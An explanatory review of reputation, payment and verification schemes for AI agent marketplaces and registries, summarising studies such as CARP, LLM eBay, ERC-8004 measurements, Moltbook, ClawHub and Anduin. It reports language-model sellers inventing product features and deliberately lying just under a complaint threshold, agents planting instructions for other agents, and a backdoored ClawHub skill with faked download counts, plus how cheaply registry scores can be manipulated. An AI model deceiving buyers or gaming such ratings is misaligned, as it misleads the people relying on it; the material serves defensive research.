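Even when the sellers were instructed to be honest, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. When models acted as buyers and had to choose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, Gemma-3-27B chose the false listing 80 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at least 95 per cent of the time. An agent that chooses tools by their descriptions may be just as easy to mislead.

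Yang and colleagues' penalty rule, CARP, stores a single number r between 0 and 1 for each seller. After a round with complaint rate D, the update is

new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The result stays between 0 and 1. The constant ρ sets how fast a reputation recovers, and c sets the general severity of penalties. A complaint rate below the threshold τ carries no penalty. With mistaken complaints at 5 per cent, Yang and colleagues set τ to 7.5 per cent. The factor 1 + λr makes penalties larger for trusted sellers, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise them less and so complain less often when misled. With λ = 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is about 4.6 times as large for a seller at r = 1 as for one near zero.

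In markets of 30 sellers over five rounds, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP and 96 per cent under a beta reputation score. The beta score counts mistaken complaints as failures, so even a perfect seller can't stay near 1. A lower score means fewer sales in this market, but in a registry that only ranks tools, an equal deduction for every honest provider would leave their order unchanged.

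CARP also gave the best overall result for consumers and honest sellers with all four models tested. This is partly a result of the experiment's setup, because Yang and colleagues set λ from an assumption about how scrutiny declines with reputation. A platform can't observe that decline in its complaint data and would need audits to measure it.

Yang and colleagues compared four versions of a six-round market to separate the effect of losing reputation from the effect of receiving advice. Surprisingly, sellers that lost reputation and sales for lying, but received only a neutral note, fabricated almost as much as sellers that faced no penalty. Sellers changed their behaviour when they received a more specific note, called SPARC, after their score fell. It told them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider recent behaviour that might have lowered them, without mentioning honesty.

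With SPARC and a memory that retained the lesson, the share of invented features fell by 57 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and 62 in Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that had invented the most. It fell by 17 points in GPT-4.1 mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the memory, sellers went back to inventing features as soon as their scores recovered. Explaining the penalty in every round's prompt worked less well than SPARC and left the share near 50 per cent.

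This weakens the case for deterrence by scores alone. The formulas for spot checks and penalties assume a provider that notices lost business and works out the cause, which these models largely failed to do in six rounds. A marketplace that runs the sellers itself can add a note to their prompts, but an open registry can't edit the prompts of sellers it doesn't run. Its scores can still protect buyers by steering them to other sellers, even if they don't change the seller's behavior.

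The same weakness limited deliberate gaming. Yang and colleagues told some sellers to lie only as much as they could without reaching the complaint threshold. A seller that calculated perfectly could have misled about 2 per cent of buyers without losing any reputation. The models lied too much and were penalised, inventing 47 to 77 per cent of the features they added. The beta score limited the harm from these sellers about as well as CARP did. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger model might find the threshold by trial and error. More capable sellers could therefore respond better to penalties but also exploit the rules more precisely.

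### Checking a claim instead of keeping a record

A platform that can test a provider's claim directly may not need the provider's history. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market for fine-tuned language models. A buyer who wants a model with a particular writing style saves training costs by starting from a model with a similar style. Sellers may misstate a model's style to attract more buyers.

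The platform runs each model on hidden prompts and converts the style of its output into a list of numbers. The seller's expected payment per sale falls with the square of the difference between this measurement and the seller's claim. The reduction is capped to protect honest sellers from a single bad measurement. Buyers see the average of the claim and the measurement. Exaggeration can still be profitable if it attracts enough extra buyers to offset the lower payment per sale, so the scheme doesn't guarantee honesty in every market.

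Shen and colleagues simulated a market with 500 buyers and 50 sellers, and 40 per cent of the sellers misstated their style. The table shows the total benefit to the market as a percentage of what it would be if buyers knew every model's true style.

| Information and payment | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|
| Sellers' claims only | 85.5% |
| Claims plus measurement, fixed payment | 93.6% |
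| Claims plus measurement, payment tied to accuracy | 96.3% |

Measurement alone accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, and the payment rule accounted for the rest. The sellers in this simulation followed set rules for misreporting, so it doesn't show what a language model would do to attract buyers. In a smaller experiment with real fine-tuned models, the full scheme reduced the number of training steps by 8.5 per cent compared with relying on sellers' claims. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 15.9 per cent, so the true reduction could be very small.

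The scheme covers a single round and deliberately leaves out reputation. That suits a product whose buyers all receive the same file, because the platform can test the file before anyone pays for it. But a hosted tool can pass that test and run different code the next day, and only later checks or a record of later outcomes would reveal the change.

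## Measurements of reputation registries in use

In the experiments described so far, the researchers set up the markets themselves. ERC-8004, the proposed standard for agent registries, has been in public use since January 2026, and anyone can read its records because they are stored on blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected these records from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026.

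### What an ERC-8004 registry stores

The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry collects feedback. The validation registry, intended for independent checks of an agent's work, had not yet gone live on the three chains.

Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BSC. These shares may have changed since May, because *AgentValve* counts more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

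A feedback record contains a number and two free-text tags that label what the number measures, such as uptime. The number can be negative or as large as 10^38. Raters can link to a file with more detail, but the registry doesn't check the file. They can later revoke a record, which marks it as revoked without deleting it. Any account can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators.

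The registry doesn't keep a score for each agent. To get one, a caller gives the function getSummary the agent, a list of raters and, optionally, tags. The function returns the plain average of the matching records that haven't been revoked, so callers who choose different raters or tags can get different scores for the same agent.

Unlike a beta-binomial score, this average has no prior and no forgetting, and the registry keeps every record instead of two counters. The findings about who files reports, and at what cost, apply to any open registry that has equally cheap accounts and requires no proof of use. The findings about extreme numbers don't apply to success and failure counters, because each report can raise a counter by at most one.

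| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of filing one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
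| Records from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

### Mixed scales and extreme values

The standard deliberately leaves the choice of tags to developers, so the records mix ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. An average across all tags can be meaningless. For example, a tool with a 1 (yes) for being reachable and a 95 for quality averages 48, which puts it below a tool whose only record is a 60 for quality.

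Selecting a single tag doesn't always help. On Ethereum, the 19 records tagged "review" have a median of 4 but an upper quartile of 86, apparently because some raters used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. On Base, all 2,946 records tagged "trade" have the value 0, so they can't distinguish one agent from another. Counting successes and failures avoids mixed scales, but raters still have to agree on what counts as a success.

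Because the numbers are almost unlimited, one record can move any average to any target. If an agent has n records with an average of m, the value that moves the average to t is

(n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and a single record of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to 0. In practice, values below 0 or above 100 were rare. Xiong and colleagues found 784 of them on Base, and 730 of these were revenue figures.

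If the registry only accepted values from 0 to 100, an attacker would need more records, but usually not many. Among ratings that seemed to use this scale, the median agent on each chain needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

Scores are easy to move because most rated agents have few records. The average was 2.0 records per rated agent on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. With rating values limited, lowering the most-rated agent's average to 90 would take 171 ratings of 0, but at Base prices these would cost only 46 cents in total.

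A prior would increase the cost of raising an agent's score, but the cost would still be low. Suppose an agent has a single rating of 80. One rating of 100 lifts its plain average to 90. Under the flat prior, with each rating split between two counters, the agent starts at 0.60 and needs nine perfect ratings to reach 0.90. On Base, nine ratings cost 2.4 cents, compared with 0.27 cents for one.

### Feedback without evidence of use

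A rater's linked file can include proof of payment or refer to a particular task. Almost no files did either, as the table shows, but both fields are optional, so a genuine customer may leave them blank.

Xiong and colleagues also checked whether raters on Base had ever sent a payment in the form that x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback. The test can overcount customers because it accepts a payment to anyone, even if the rater never paid the agent it rated. But it also misses customers who paid in another way or from another wallet, and those who used a free service.

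Since the registry requires no evidence, a false report costs only the blockchain fee. The median fee was between $0.0027 and $0.055, and because one record is enough for the attack, this is also the attack's median cost. Agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a record there. This ratio gives a sense of scale, but past revenue doesn't measure the profit an attacker would gain from a better score.

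### Raters with a common source of funds

A new wallet normally needs some of the chain's currency to pay the fees for submitting feedback. Xiong and colleagues looked up the account that first sent currency to each rater. If that account was itself a rater, they traced its first funder too. They flagged raters whose funding led back to the same account. For example, if a publisher funds wallets 1 and 2, and wallet 2 funds wallet 3, they would flag all three. They also linked wallets on different chains that shared a funder, but they did not count smart contracts as funders.

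This test can flag independent raters. Two strangers may have the same first funder because they withdrew money from the same exchange or because the same platform set up their wallets. Ignoring smart contracts removes some shared services, but exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often the test wrongly flags independent raters.

Their payment data give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 records include proof of payment, and 669 of them cite a real payment, nearly always made through one marketplace's escrow account. The test flags 713 of the 770 records, so at least 612 flagged records cite a real payment. Some of these may come from publishers who paid themselves or copied someone else's proof, and others from genuine customers whose wallets had a common funder.

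The test also misses some coordinated raters, because an attacker can fund each wallet from a different exchange or through a smart contract. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Of these wallets, 79 made no further transactions. At the median fee, all 800 records would have cost about $2.

Coordinated feedback isn't always false praise. On BSC, one account funded 20 raters that wrote about three quarters of all feedback on the chain, 21,863 records covering 312 agents. They wrote 6,295 of these in a single day, which suggests automation. But 73 per cent of their scores were 70, which is an odd score to give if the aim is to promote an agent.

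Among agents that also had feedback from other raters, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC and 0.2 on Base. These averages still mix scales, so part of each shift may come from the tags the flagged raters used. The evidence of deliberate promotion is strongest on Ethereum, where flagged raters rated 81 per cent of the rated agents that had a valid file and a listed service.

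The percentages of flagged raters are therefore better evidence of shared funding than of fraud. Even so, an agent that wants feedback only from raters with no known link to one another is left with about 12,000 of the 155,300 records.

### Choosing whose feedback to count

According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification warns that summaries are vulnerable to Sybil attacks unless the caller filters the raters, which is why getSummary requires a list of raters. Quicknode (2026), which runs a search site for the registries, says the standard lets applications choose how to filter because no single policy suits every use. Quicknode's site gives less weight to feedback from wallets with little history. *ERC-8004* also gives examples of feedback that includes proof of an x402 payment.

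Starting from trusted raters covers few agents in practice, though it is sound in theory. The average rater on Ethereum has rated 2.5 agents, so ten average raters would cover at most 25 of the 1,559 rated agents. On Base, ten would cover at most 93 of 28,592. The caller also has to know which raters are honest, and Xiong and colleagues say that the services meant to rate the raters don't exist yet.

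Xiong and colleagues propose several changes to the standard, which they have not tested:

- a fixed range and unit for each tag
- a median or trimmed average in place of the plain average
- a limit on how much each rater, and each group of raters with a common funder, can contribute
- a reference to a verified payment or task in every record
- a cost of giving feedback that rises with its influence

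A limit per rater is necessary, since one rater on Base had filed 1,181 records about the same agent. An exact median needs more memory than an average because it requires all the values. It also gives little protection to an agent with two honest ratings, because three false ones are enough to control the median.

### Upvotes and model judges on Moltbook

Many platforms already count likes or upvotes, which would be an easy substitute for verified outcomes if they reflected quality. Chard and colleagues tested whether they do, using data from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. They had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters against a written rubric, for 14,966 ratings in all. About 73 per cent of the agents averaged above 0.65, and 10 per cent below 0.35.

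An agent's average rating was almost uncorrelated with its upvotes (r = 0.03) and with its karma, the platform's own score (r = 0.02). Median karma was 117 among low-rated agents and 116 among high-rated ones.

Three comments give only a noisy estimate of an agent's quality, which weakens any correlation, but not enough to hide a strong one. Even if only a quarter of the variation in average ratings reflected lasting differences between agents, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation with upvotes only from 0.03 to 0.06. The sample includes only very active agents, though, and upvotes might be more informative across the whole platform.

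The result also depends on whether the model's ratings measure quality. A second model, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the same comments, and its ratings correlated strongly with the first model's (r = 0.85). The two models agreed least on middling comments. The correlation shows that they apply the rubric similarly, but both could still reward the same superficial features, such as fluent writing. There was no independent measure of quality to compare them with.

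A model judge is most convincing when the fault is visible in the text. The judge found 18 attempts to plant instructions for other agents, but most low-rated comments were merely careless. Low-rated agents averaged 0.73 for good faith and 0.23 for reasoning. A judge that sees only a tool's output would miss faults such as the misread supplier names in the converter example.

The ratings would also have little effect on Cairn's published scores. Chard and colleagues gave each rating half weight, so three perfect ratings would raise a new agent's score only from 0.50 to 0.57.

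In a separate test of the tools and data sources in Cairn's live log, Chard and colleagues used 894 recorded tasks as search queries and checked whether Cairn found the tool or source that the agent had used. The right one was among the first five results in 65 per cent of searches. The figure was 34 per cent for tools and sources with mostly negative reports and 72 per cent for the rest, because descriptions of failures resemble the original task less closely. An agent that searches by task may therefore never see the warnings it needs most.

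### Inflated download counts

Download counts are even easier to collect than upvotes, but a download happens before the user knows whether the product works. The count is also easy to fake if the registry doesn't check for repeated downloads.

The best-documented cases come from ClawHub, a catalogue of add-ons, called skills, for the agent OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot, then Moltbot). Skills let the agent do jobs such as managing email. In early 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a backdoor on ClawHub as a demonstration. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*, he says he used a simple flaw to raise its download count to more than 4,000. ClawHub did not limit the rate of downloads or check for repeated downloads by the same person. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* separately reports the demonstration.

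*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a second flaw. The developers had left a function for updating download counts open to the public, so anyone could raise the count of any skill without limit. Silverfort demonstrated the attack with a skill that appeared to manage calendars and email.

Both accounts come from people who attacked the counter themselves, and Silverfort has a commercial interest in publicising security flaws. The accounts show that ClawHub's counts could be false, but not how many other publishers inflated their counts or how many of the downloads on ClawHub were genuine.

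### Ranking providers by payments

Payments are harder to fake than downloads because somebody has to spend money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ranks providers using only x402 payment records. Its data cover 157 days from March to August 2026 and include 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million in total. The median payment was one cent.

Anduin starts from the providers that a particular buyer has already paid, finds other buyers who paid the same providers, and then looks at where else those buyers spent money. It doesn't just count payments, because publishers can cheaply pay themselves.

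Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4. A second buyer has paid $8 each to P and a new provider Q, and a third has paid $1 to each. Anduin treats the payments as pipes that lead from the first buyer through P and the other two buyers to Q. Under ordinary maximum flow, Q scores 4, because no more than $4 can leave the first buyer. Many providers reach this ceiling and tie. A variant called amplified flow therefore multiplies the capacity of the first pipe by the number of other buyers who have paid both P and Q. That number is two here, so Q scores 8.

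An attacker can create any number of buyers and have them pay its own provider at almost no cost. But it has to pay honest providers such as P to connect those buyers to the real buyer. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score can't exceed what the attacker spends on these payments, however many identities it uses. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the real buyer already uses and that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider.

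Ramji and colleagues tested the rankings' accuracy by using 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 paid a suitable new provider in the following 30 days. That provider was one of 381 candidates on average. The table also shows how much an attacker would have to spend to reach first place, or the top 25, on all 813 buyers' lists.

| Ranking by | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
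|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers with a provider in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow is about as accurate as counting buyers with a provider in common, and it makes first place 23 times as expensive. The cost rises to $8,259, or 20 per cent of everything the 813 buyers had spent. The protection is weaker when an attacker targets one large buyer. Reaching the top of the largest buyer's list would cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. The attacker's net cost is lower if it can use or resell the services it buys from honest providers.

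A correct prediction shows where a buyer went next, but not whether the job succeeded. In 51.1 per cent of the buyer–provider pairs, the buyer had paid only once. Some of these buyers may have left dissatisfied, but their payments still improve the provider's ranking, whereas a rating system can record failed jobs. The security proof also does not cover a provider that attracts honest buyers with good work and then starts behaving badly.

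Anduin needs much more data than two counters per provider. For the 3,649 providers that at least two buyers had paid, the counters would be 7,298 numbers. Anduin has to store a weight for every pair of buyer and provider, or at least 136,646 numbers for the same 90 days. Anyone can rebuild this network because the payments are public, but the network grows with the number of buyers.

Keeping 30 days of payments instead of 90 would reduce the storage without making the first choice less accurate. With 30 days, amplified flow picked the right provider 24.7 per cent of the time, although the right provider was missing from more of the candidate lists. With 15 days, accuracy fell to 12.9 per cent. Buyers and providers without any history don't benefit. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list.

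### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve* limits how much agents can lose when a ranking is wrong, rather than trying to improve the ranking. The protocol also uses a network of trust, but each link has a capacity measured in money. A payment goes directly to the provider, and the protocol reserves the same amount of capacity along a path of links from the buyer to the provider. If there isn't enough free capacity, it rejects the payment.

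If the buyer leaves positive feedback, the reserved capacity becomes available again and the buyer's direct link to the provider grows by the amount paid. Neutral feedback only releases the capacity, and negative feedback removes it permanently.

Suppose two honest agents each have a link with a capacity of $10 to an attacker's accounts, and no other links lead to those accounts. Honest agents can then have at most $20 at risk with the attacker at any time, even if it creates 10,000 more accounts. A new provider gets its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. Only a few initial accounts, which the protocol assumes are honest, can grant these first links.

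A malicious buyer could use negative feedback to destroy capacity that honest agents need. To limit this, the protocol gives buyers links to honest providers only after they pay honest providers, and it restricts path length. With paths of at most four links, for example, attackers can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents for each dollar they pay to honest agents.

The developers tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on artificial data. Losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. It cost about $0.04 to $0.21 to admit a common payment, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment in the Anduin data. The protocol is therefore too expensive for typical small payments and better suited to larger jobs.

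The limit also depends on buyers noticing bad work. If a buyer gives no feedback before the deadline, the protocol treats the feedback as neutral and releases the capacity, so the provider can cheat the next customer for the same amount. If the buyer wrongly reports a success, the capacity grows. The limit covers only the price of the service, so a five-cent tool that leaks a customer list puts five cents of capacity at risk, whatever the list is worth.
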